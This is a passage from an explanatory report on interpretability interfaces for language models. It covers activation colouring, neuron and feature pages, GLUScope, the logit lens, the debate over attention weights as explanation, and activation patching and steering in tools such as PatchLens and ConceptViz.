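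| Details from the report (five tasks) | Which of five states has the highest median household income? | The linked interface was faster than both others, which did not differ significantly |

The linked interface cut the average time by about 80% for easy tasks and 50% for difficult ones compared with the report alone. It saved the least time, about 33%, on a comparison of two states. Participants rated the linked interface nearly twice as high as the others for ease, speed and overall satisfaction. When they had the unlinked list, many clicked on a name and were visibly annoyed when nothing happened. They mostly ignored the list for questions about details.

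This is good evidence that adding a view without a link may achieve very little. The size of the benefit is less certain for other displays, because North and Shneiderman compared the linked interface with scrolling through a long report and did not aim to test it against the best available alternative. They tested only the link between an overview and details, and called for separate studies of brushing and of links that load new items.

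The census display also had an exact join. Clicking Georgia in the list always brought up Georgia in the report and could not hide a relevant state. In LSTMVis or an attribution graph, a click can return a plausible set of passages or features even though a threshold has removed the most important one. North and Shneiderman's participants never had to notice such an omission, so the time they saved doesn't show whether users of these tools would notice one.

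## Activity shown within the text

North and Shneiderman's participants saved time because the link between views spared them a search. Colouring words by a neuron's activation removes the search altogether. But each word can have only one shade at a time, so a coloured passage can show only one neuron, head or feature. Its appearance also depends heavily on the rule that turns numbers into colours.

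### From an activation to a shade

The simplest rule makes the colour behind token $i$ more opaque as its activation $a_i$ rises:

$$o_i = \frac{\max(a_i, 0)}{a_{\max}}$$

An opacity of 0 leaves the word on plain white, and an opacity of 1 gives it the full colour. The designer has to decide whether $a_{\max}$ is the largest activation in the passage or in a whole reference collection. In the invented example below, the neuron's highest activation in the collection is 8.

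| | The | dog | chased | its | tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Opacity, scaled to the passage | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Opacity, scaled to the collection | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Opacity by size, with a second hue for negatives | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 (negative) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Scaling to the passage gives "dog" the full colour, and a reader would think the neuron responds to dogs. Scaling to the collection leaves the sentence almost white, which is more accurate, since 0.4 is only a twentieth of the neuron's maximum. The last row shows that the largest response is to "chased" and is negative.

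Leaving negative activations white hides little in GPT-2, where activations barely go below zero. But most recent models have gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's vector from the residual stream, so it changes the stream as much as a positive activation of the same size.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected separate sets of passages for the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron's most negative activations occur in passages that mention Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington State. Its most positive ones occur in passages that mention the Eastern Sierra and beers from the East Coast. A display that left negative values white would hide the first group, and the neuron would appear to respond only to "east".

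### Pieces of words and missing context

The software colours individual tokens, which may be only parts of the words readers see. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, the last token of "Colosseum" is "um". A neuron that responds to the monument may become active only once the model has processed the whole name. The software then colours only "um", and a reader may wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to a syllable.

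Colouring the whole word avoids this mistake but can cause the opposite one. Neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to fragments. A description that lists pieces such as "ab", "LAB", "CAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ" predicts its activations far better than one about stability and reliability. If the software coloured all of "stability", readers would probably choose the wrong description. Averaging over a word also makes long words look weak, because activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 average only 2. Colouring the exact token and outlining the rest of the word is safer.

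The amount of surrounding text shown also matters, because earlier words can change a token's activation. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that depend on properties of the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A reader who sees only a few words may find no spelling that identifies the variety, and will look for the explanation in whichever ordinary word is coloured.

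Later words can't affect the activation, but they often show what the model was about to predict. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text to judge context.

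### What a neuron page contains

A neuron page collects coloured passages for one neuron, usually with statistics and a label. An early example is Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda published in 2022. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe it in *GLUScope* as a website that shows the strongest activations of every neuron in a range of models but provides little other information and has not kept up with newer models.

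OpenAI's neuron viewer, part of a 2024 set of tools focused on GPT-2 small, has most of the features a neuron page can contain. It shows passages from several ranges of activation, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. It also lists the tokens that best match the neuron's input and output weights, neurons that appear to have similar weights, and a tentative explanation by GPT-4. OpenAI had introduced such explanations in 2023. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* quotes OpenAI's account of then grouping similar explanations and asking GPT-4 to name each group, which let readers browse neurons by subject.

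The related output tokens come from $w_{\text{out}}$, the vector that the neuron's activation multiplies. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, has one number per vocabulary token, and the page shows the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers. If no later layer changed the result, a positive activation would most directly promote the tokens with the highest numbers and suppress those with the lowest. A negative activation would have the opposite effect.

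Feature pages have similar lists, and many entries are word pieces. On one Neuronpedia page, for a feature in layer 8, "liness" has the highest score, 1.12, and the next few tokens include "ashore", "robe", "cleaner" and "se". The reader has to work out that "liness" completes "cleanliness" and "se" completes "cleanse". "Ashore" and "robe" don't obviously fit. "Yip" and "PsyNetMessage" have the lowest scores and probably aren't useful for understanding the feature.

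Most readers will look at the machine-written label first. To produce one, Choi and colleagues run the model on web text and chats and keep the passages with the strongest activations. A language model reads 10 to 20 of these passages, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. It repeats this 25 times with varying selections of passages. Another model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new passages. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the highest-scoring description becomes the label.

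Comparing several candidate descriptions is important. The five candidates for neuron 8883, for example, scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01, so a page that printed the first suggestion would usually have printed a poor one. Across a sample of neurons, machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61 and human-written ones 0.55. But this comparison favours the machine-written descriptions, because they had already scored higher than other candidates on the same kind of score.

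The test passages also come mostly from the top of the range, with 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones for each neuron. The random passages lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, but a description can still score well without fitting moderate activations. Choi and colleagues report that some of the model behaviours they wanted to explain depended on weaker activity, which their descriptions might not cover.

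Labels of this kind describe when a neuron is active, which can differ from what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the same Llama model. It promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Choi and colleagues' label for the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the token through negative activations, so "John" would appear among the suppressed tokens on a page that assumed positive activations.

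Showing two labels for the same feature can alert readers that a label may be wrong. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled one GPT-2 small feature as mentions of "clean", while GPT-4o mini labelled it as variations of "clear". Either label alone would have looked convincing, but a reader who sees both will probably check the passages.

### GLUScope and the four sign combinations

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope because earlier tools treat a neuron's activation as the result of a single measurement. A gated neuron makes two measurements of the residual stream $x$, one with the vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ and the other with $w_{\text{in}}$, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called Swish:

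$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For negative numbers it returns small negative values, never below about −0.28. A positive gate therefore lets the second measurement through, while a negative one nearly blocks it. The table shows the result for each combination of signs when the measurements have sizes 2 and 3.

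| $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ | $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ | Swish of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

A positive activation can come from two positive measurements or two negative ones, but two positive measurements give a much larger result. For gate values $z$ and $-z$, the activations differ in size by a factor of $e^z$, which is about 7.4 when $z = 2$. A page that lists only the largest positive activations will therefore show almost no cases in which both measurements are negative.

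GLUScope gives each combination its own column of statistics and its own passages. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B-0424, a model with public training data, on 45,734 texts containing just over 20 million tokens. A table at the top of each page gives each combination's frequency and the average and extreme values of the activation and of the quantities that produce it. Below the table are 16 passages for each of the four quantities in each combination, or up to 256 in total. The software colours only tokens where that combination occurred, and pointing at a token shows its exact values. Each passage ends two tokens after the one of interest, so the reader can see what came next.

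The main demonstration uses neuron 31.9634, in the last of the model's 32 layers. Its $w_{\text{out}}$ closely matches the direction that promotes "again" and a few similar tokens, while $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ match the opposite direction. Because $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected their measurements to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive.

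In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other measurement was negative, which gives a negative activation. The next token in the strongest of these passages was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious connection with "again". The neuron may suppress "again" where a competing adverb belongs, since a negative activation subtracts the "again" direction. Switching the neuron off at those tokens would test this.

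The pattern they were looking for appeared when both measurements were negative, which happened in 17.34% of cases. Here, "again" was often the correct next token or at least a plausible one, as after "once". If "again" is already a likely prediction, the residual stream points partly in the "again" direction, and both measurements are negative because their weight vectors point in the opposite direction. The product of the two measurements is positive, so the neuron adds more of "again" to the stream, strengthening a prediction that earlier layers have begun to make.

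The other two combinations, together about 15% of cases, had no obvious pattern. When both measurements were positive, the strongest activation was on "door" before "often", and the next was on the "es" of "volcanoes" before "body". A list of the largest positive activations would have shown these passages, and a reader would have given up on a neuron that does something quite simple.

Sampling from several activation ranges, as OpenAI's viewer does, might not have helped much either. An activation of 0.72 can come from two negative measurements, as in the table, or from a gate of 0.5 and a second measurement of 2.3. A sample of moderate activations would mix the two cases.

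The website covers only a few selected neurons, because nobody could read a page for every neuron. Users can create pages for others, or study all the neurons together, from the published activation data without running the model again. Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons whose $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ point in more nearly opposite directions tend to have a positive gate more often. Neuron 31.9634 fits this trend. The evidence so far that the tool is useful comes from its builders' own findings.

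### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a neuron is noticeably active on 100,000 of the 20 million tokens in a collection. Its activation is between 9 and 12 on 1,000 of them, all in legal documents, and between 4 and 8 on the other 99,000, all in recipes. The 16 passages with the strongest activation will all be legal, so a person or a language model reading them will label the neuron "legal language", which is wrong for 99% of the tokens on which it is active. If the collection had no legal documents, the label would be about cooking.

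Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues for the finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The top passages depend on both the neuron and the available text, so a coherent set is weak evidence that the neuron has only one use. Showing more top passages doesn't solve this, because in the invented example the top 900 are also legal text.

One defence of showing examples with strong activations is that weak activations may have little effect on the model's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

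These results are a good reason to ignore the majority of tokens, where activity is near zero, but they don't justify showing only 16 passages. The top 3% of 20 million tokens is 600,000 tokens, and both the legal documents and the recipes would be among them. A page could show a random sample from that top 3%, give the share of tokens in each part of the activity range, and list the strongest passages separately.

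### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean

Cammarata's essay is about how a neuron can look more disorderly than it is, whereas selective examples can make one look simpler. Researchers call a neuron "polysemantic" if it seems to have several unrelated jobs. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones because those concepts rarely occur together. If so, researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate these concepts before they can study the network. Cammarata helped establish this view but now argues that much of the evidence for it came from faults in architecture, tools and interpretation.

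His best-known example is from InceptionV1, an early image model. Researchers had long seen cat faces and the fronts of cars in a grid of images that activated one of its neurons, and had concluded that the neuron combined two unrelated things. Cammarata looked at the grid again and saw a V shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter because a loose description such as "animals and objects" would not have ruled them out.

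Colouring text by activation doesn't always show what a neuron responds to. The blog thezvi, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. Even if every passage and activation on the page had been correct, a reader would have seen an arbitrary mixture unless the page also showed a decoded or translated version beside the original.

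Cammarata attributes most of the remaining disorder to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually takes on related uses during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without that history, the three look unrelated.

He also reports a preliminary count for Qwen3-32B, using "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of one neuron) as the unit. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the count depends heavily on the threshold for weak activations. The *Titanic* neuron, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says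 he included an overall number partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

Many people compared the 90% with a 2023 figure from Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, the two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL is a much older model, the recent count treats the two sides of a neuron separately, and "one main job" is a different standard from the earlier measure of interpretability.

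GPT-2 XL itself provides a better comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, but the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

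Nanda, who now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The "iy" neuron is a good example of the disagreement. Someone who knows how it developed can call its three uses one family, but a reader who has to predict where it will be active next needs to see all three. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it.

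A description should predict activations it wasn't based on, which is a better test than whether it sounds unified. Tigges and colleagues gave machine-written descriptions to another model, which used them to distinguish passages on which a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions also activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are encouraging, but random text is an easy comparison. In the earlier example, the description "legal language" would separate the top passages from random text even though it doesn't cover the recipes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

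Two other studies give partial support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, although a sparse unit is not necessarily one that people understand. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, but a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Overall, neurons look considerably more readable than they did in 2023, but the evidence doesn't show that a short label fully describes 90% of them.

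### Intermediate states printed as tokens

A neuron page colours words that are already in the text. The logit lens prints words the model hasn't produced. It takes the residual stream at some layer and position, $h$, and treats it as if it were the final state:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h))$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before unembedding, $W_U$ is again the unembedding matrix, and softmax is the formula that also turns a head's scores into attention weights. The usual display is a grid of layers against token positions. Each cell contains the most probable token and is shaded by that token's probability or a related quantity.

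The shade is essential because every cell prints its most probable token, even when that probability is low. If the vocabulary were only "Rome", "Paris" and "the", scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give "Rome" a probability of 0.67. Scores of 0.1, 0 and 0 would give it 0.36, barely more than the others, but the grid would still print "Rome". In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the most probable token may have a probability of 1% or less.

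Early layers are the hardest to interpret. The final state is the current state plus everything that later layers add:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h + \sum_{k} u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the update from each remaining layer. The logit lens leaves out the whole sum. This matters little one layer before the end, but at layer 5 of 80 it leaves out nearly all the model's work. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

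One of the philosophy students in their workshop tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The grid shows only that the intermediate states were close to the direction for "steward". Finding out whether "steward" affected the answer would require changing those states.

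PatchLens gives each prompt token a row and each layer a column, with arrows that follow the residual stream from one layer to the next. Clicking a cell opens a ranked list of ten tokens, which often shows more than the top token alone. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the list for "Tower" at layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third, so a grid of top tokens would hide "Paris", the word the prompt leads to. The list also marks the token that the model predicts after the whole prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the list for "um" in "The Colosseum is in the city of" includes "Rome" at layer 40, although the next word in the prompt is "is".

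The click also highlights the selected row and column, as in a spreadsheet, and shades a region extending up and to the left, which contains the earlier layers and positions from which information could have reached the cell. For a cell in the fifth row and tenth column, these are the first nine columns of the first five rows, or 45 cells. The software dims the rest of the grid. A beginner can see that "um" can't draw on "city", which comes later. The region doesn't show which of the 45 cells the model used. PatchLens lets the user investigate that by dragging a cell onto another prompt's grid to patch it.

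Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, while Llama-3.1-405B has 126, so users can collapse groups of layers or show every second layer. An amber band marks where columns are missing. Larger steps can hide more, since a token that leads for five layers may never appear if the grid shows only every eighth layer. Two people who tried an early version found the interface crowded, but Lincroft and colleagues kept the grid dense so that users could follow a prediction across the layers.

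Other lenses are meant to make intermediate states more readable. The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, is named after the matrix that describes how each entry of one vector changes in response to small changes in another. In principle, such a matrix can approximate the effect of later layers on an intermediate state before the software converts it to tokens. Shone and Dunlap use what they call the J-lens to read the vectors that neurons add to the stream. The result is still a ranked list of tokens, so the display can stay the same, but grids made with different lenses may show different words for the same prompt.

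Lincroft and colleagues chose the ordinary logit lens because researchers have to fit the Jacobian lens separately to each model, which would limit how many models PatchLens could offer. The logit lens also uses the model's own unembedding matrix, whereas a fitted lens adds a step that the model doesn't perform and that the interface would have to explain. They accept that the logit lens gives less faithful readings. It is probably the right choice for a beginner's first grid, but a researcher making claims about early layers should check whether another lens gives the same answer.

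### Explanations beside the figure

A grid of tokens still needs a written explanation, and where the explanation is placed can affect how useful it is. Research on instruction has found that people learn better when words are close to the parts of a picture they describe, which is called the spatial contiguity effect. If the explanation is on another page, readers have to remember it while they look for the right part of the picture, or remember the picture while they read. This research concerns general teaching materials, so it supports placing a note about the logit lens beside the grid but doesn't show how much the note would improve anyone's understanding of a language model.

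Lincroft and colleagues apply the same idea to warnings. They argue that each view needs a plain statement of what the technique shows and doesn't show, and that readers won't connect a caveat with a result if the two appear separately. In a pilot with ten philosophy students, an instructor explained the logit lens and activation patching before anyone used the software, and several students didn't remember the difference between the two. The team then expanded the tutorial inside PatchLens and linked to explanations from each view. This is a sensible response, though the pilot didn't compare placements of the explanations.

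Permanent explanations take space from the data, so PatchLens shows some of its text only on request. Its hints first point the user to part of the grid, then become more specific, and the last one lets the user load a working example. A definition can stay hidden until the user clicks, but a warning that changes how someone should read the result should be visible from the start. On a neuron page, the warning might be a line under the label that reads "Written by a language model from the 20 strongest passages."

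Placing a label next to its examples carries a risk that ordinary teaching materials seldom have, because a machine-written label may be wrong. A reader who sees "legal language" above 16 legal passages will take the match as confirmation that the label is right, although the label was generated from passages like these. Adding a few passages from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which the labelling model was not given, would give the reader a chance to notice if the neuron also responds to other text, such as recipes.

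## Controls for changing internal activity

Some interfaces now let users change a model's internal activity with a mouse to test whether it affects a particular answer. A display of attention weights can correctly show that "its" attends to "dog" with a weight of 0.75 without showing whether this affects the model's answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how far attention weights explain a prediction.

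### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks that label a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. These networks have a single attention step, which averages one vector $h_t$ per word and turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t r_t\Big), \qquad r_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

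Here $a_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The number $r_t$ measures how strongly word $t$'s vector favours the positive label.

Jain and Wallace ran three tests. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 means the same order. They then shuffled the weights at random. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01.

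In one negative review, the network attended heavily to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Changing the attention weights to emphasise "was" left the probability at 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map presenting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading, because a map highlighting "was" would be equally justified.

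Such alternatives are easy to find because the formula requires only that new weights sum to 1 and keep $\sum_t a_t r_t$ the same. The average review has 179 tokens, so the weights can still vary in 177 independent ways. How far they can move depends on the values of $r_t$. A recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so "was" may have nearly the same $r_t$ as "waste", and attention can then move from one to the other with almost no effect on the prediction. In the hospital notes of patients with diabetes, however, moving attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words contained most of the evidence.

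Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights aren't independent of the rest of the network, because the component that computes them is trained together with it. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and picked new weights for each text separately, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

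In their own tests, they first gave every word equal weight. On two sets of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so attention contributed little there that needed explaining. They also retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much its attention weights varied from that alone. Next, they trained a single network to imitate the original's predictions across a whole dataset while using different attention weights. This worked, but the alternative weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

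The most informative test passed the weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist and warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. Attention weights can help identify important words even when they don't determine the output.

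Neither paper tested transformer language models, where the arithmetic is different. A GPT-2 attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors with 64 entries instead of a single number. To keep that average exactly the same, new weights must meet 65 conditions, one for each entry and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. In a prompt of more than 65 tokens, other weights that give the same average always exist. In a shorter prompt they usually don't, although the change in the average may not affect later layers.

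In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax in four small language models. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16–24% more attention from five tokens away. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B and may have become worse in Llama-3.2-3B, while gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their internal states contain, not through how much attention they receive. However, they confirmed the shift in attention at a distance of five tokens but looked for effects on predictions at 40 to 90, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

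*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the tokens that receive the most attention with randomly chosen tokens, using seven language models and four tasks. It kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and checked whether the prediction survived better than it did with random sets of the same size. Attention beat the random sets more than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. But replacing the remaining tokens with words from other texts, instead of deleting them, changed the conclusion in five of the 28. For one Llama model, attention's win rate fell from 86% to 43%.

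In three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty also compared the highlighted words with words people had marked as important. The overlap had no detectable relation to how well the highlights did against chance. So a user can't judge a heat map by whether it highlights sensible words.

Researchers have kept using attention to explain models. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review by Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), found that attention was the most common basis for explanations in studies of models that combine several kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

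### What an attention display can claim

A chart of attention weights shows where a head reads from and should be titled accordingly, not "Why the model chose this word", which is a different claim. Tufanov and colleagues' tool also draws the vectors' contributions beside the weights, which helps explain the word choice but still leaves out what later layers do with those contributions.

A display could also let the user cut one connection and compare the next-token probabilities before and after. In the "its" row, the weights on "The", "dog", "chased" and "its" are 0.10, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.05. Removing "dog" and rescaling gives 0.40 for "The", 0.40 for "chased" and 0.20 for "its". Each remaining word now has four times its previous weight, so a change in the output might come from the extra attention to "The". Keeping the other weights unchanged avoids this, but the row then sums to 0.25,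 which never happens in normal use. The user should try both methods, and also cut a similarly strong connection in an unrelated head. If the unrelated cut changes the prediction just as much, the first result is weak evidence that attention to "dog" matters in particular.

### Copying a state from one prompt to another

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) divides what users can do with a model's internals into inspecting them without changing anything, steering them along a continuous scale, and editing them in a specific way. It finds that most existing interfaces serve expert auditors and few serve the general public.

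PatchLens is one of the few interfaces that let beginners edit. In the workshop that preceded it, several philosophy students described wanting such a control without being prompted, because the logit lens had shown them interesting states but not whether the model used them. The edit is activation patching, which copies a state from a source prompt into a target prompt. In the main example from Lincroft and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct runs three times:

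1. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The software keeps the intermediate states.
2. In the target run, it processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the software replaces the state at position 5, "um", with the source's state at "Tower". The model computes everything after that as usual and predicts "Paris".

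To make the change, the user drags the cell for "Tower" from the source grid onto the target grid at the same layer. A third grid then appears below the other two. Blue marks the inserted state, purple marks later cells whose values changed, and pink marks cells that the patch did not reach.

The target prompt has 10 tokens and the model has 80 layers. Information moves only to later layers and to the same or later positions, so the patch can affect positions 5 to 10 in the remaining 60 or so layers, or about 360 of the 800 cells. The last token, "of", still has its original state at layer 20, so for the answer to change, attention heads in later layers must have moved information to it from position 5. The purple cells show where values changed, but not which heads caused the changes.

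Lincroft and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the patch establishes that the output depended on the tokens the learner read in the cell. The drag copies the whole state, a vector of 8,192 numbers, but the logit lens shows only the ten tokens closest to it. Although "Paris" is on the list for "Tower", the state may affect the output by identifying the Eiffel Tower, with later layers supplying the city.

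Lincroft and colleagues are careful about the scope of their result, which covers one layer and position in one pair of prompts. A research experiment would repeat the patch at every layer and position, which takes 800 patches for this pair alone, and then use other landmarks. They turned down a request to patch several places at once because it would have made the basic idea harder to follow.

Even with single patches, a few more drags would make the conclusion much stronger.

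| State to copy into the Colosseum prompt | Expected answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| "The" from the Eiffel prompt, any layer | "Rome", with no changed values | The software doesn't alter the run by itself |
| The last token of the Eiffel prompt, final layer | "Paris" | The software copies states correctly |
| The end of another Roman landmark's name, layer 20 | "Rome" | Disruption from a foreign state isn't enough to produce "Paris" |
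| The end of a London landmark's name, layer 20 | "London" | The copied state determines the city |

The first two results are certain if the tool works, because the first token can attend only to itself and is the same in both prompts, and the model unembeds the last token's final state directly. We should expect the last two results if the state at the end of the name identifies the landmark or its city.

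### When a patch changes nothing

When a patch has no effect, a researcher can try another layer or a better pair of prompts, but Lincroft and colleagues point out that a beginner can't tell whether the result is real or comes from a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. In their pilot, prompts that ended in a space produced misleading output, and two participants lost confidence in the software before the team fixed the bug.

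PatchLens deals with this by starting learners on pre-checked prompt pairs. Learners can then try their own prompts, but nobody has checked that a patch will work on them. The first two rows of the table would be useful as a built-in self-test for those prompts.

A null result is hard to interpret even when the software works. According to Lincroft and colleagues, an unchanged output means that the relevant information was elsewhere, but it could also mean that the model had copies in two places. If two positions can each supply "Rome", replacing either one leaves the other to produce the answer, so a user who tries them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

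The effect may also be too small to change the top token. Let $D$ be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 6 in the source run and −5 in the target run. A patch that raises it to 1 has an $R$ of 0.55 and changes the answer. A patch that raises it to −0.5 has an $R$ of 0.41, not much less, but the model still answers "Rome". Showing the two scores before and after patching would keep the user from dismissing the second patch as a failure.

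### Turning a feature up or down

In ConceptViz, users steer a feature instead of copying a state. Li and colleagues add a multiple of the feature's direction $d_k$ to the model's state $x$ at the layer the feature comes from:

$$x' = x + s\,d_k$$

The user enters a prompt and chooses several strengths $s$, where positive values strengthen the feature and negative values weaken it. The software displays the resulting continuations together. For the plant feature, the prompt was "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Strengthening the feature produced more botanical words, while weakening it made the text focus more on surroundings and emotions. For "My favorite hero is", a high strength on the superhero feature produced names such as Dr. Strange, and lower strengths produced more general characters.

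These examples show that the control can change what the model writes about. They are weaker evidence for the feature's label, because a prompt about a garden leads to text about plants anyway, and with only one continuation per strength, the differences may be due to chance. A better test would generate perhaps 50 continuations at each strength, count the plant words, and repeat this with an unrelated feature whose added vector has the same length. If the label is right, the plant feature should raise the count much more than the unrelated one.

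Steering the garden prompt also can't show which meaning of "plant" the feature affects. The matrix in ConceptViz had already shown that this feature responds to "plant" in the sense of a factory. A prompt such as "The workers arrived at the" would be a better test, since the continuation could mention either greenery or machinery.

Patching inserts a state from a real run, such as the Eiffel Tower state, while in steering the user of ConceptViz chooses how much of a feature to add. If adding a large amount produces plant words, the feature can promote them, but the model may rely on other features when it writes about gardens without steering. The user can test this by subtracting $f_k d_k$, which removes exactly the activation the feature has on the prompt, and checking whether plant words become less common.

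### Editing a step in an attribution graph

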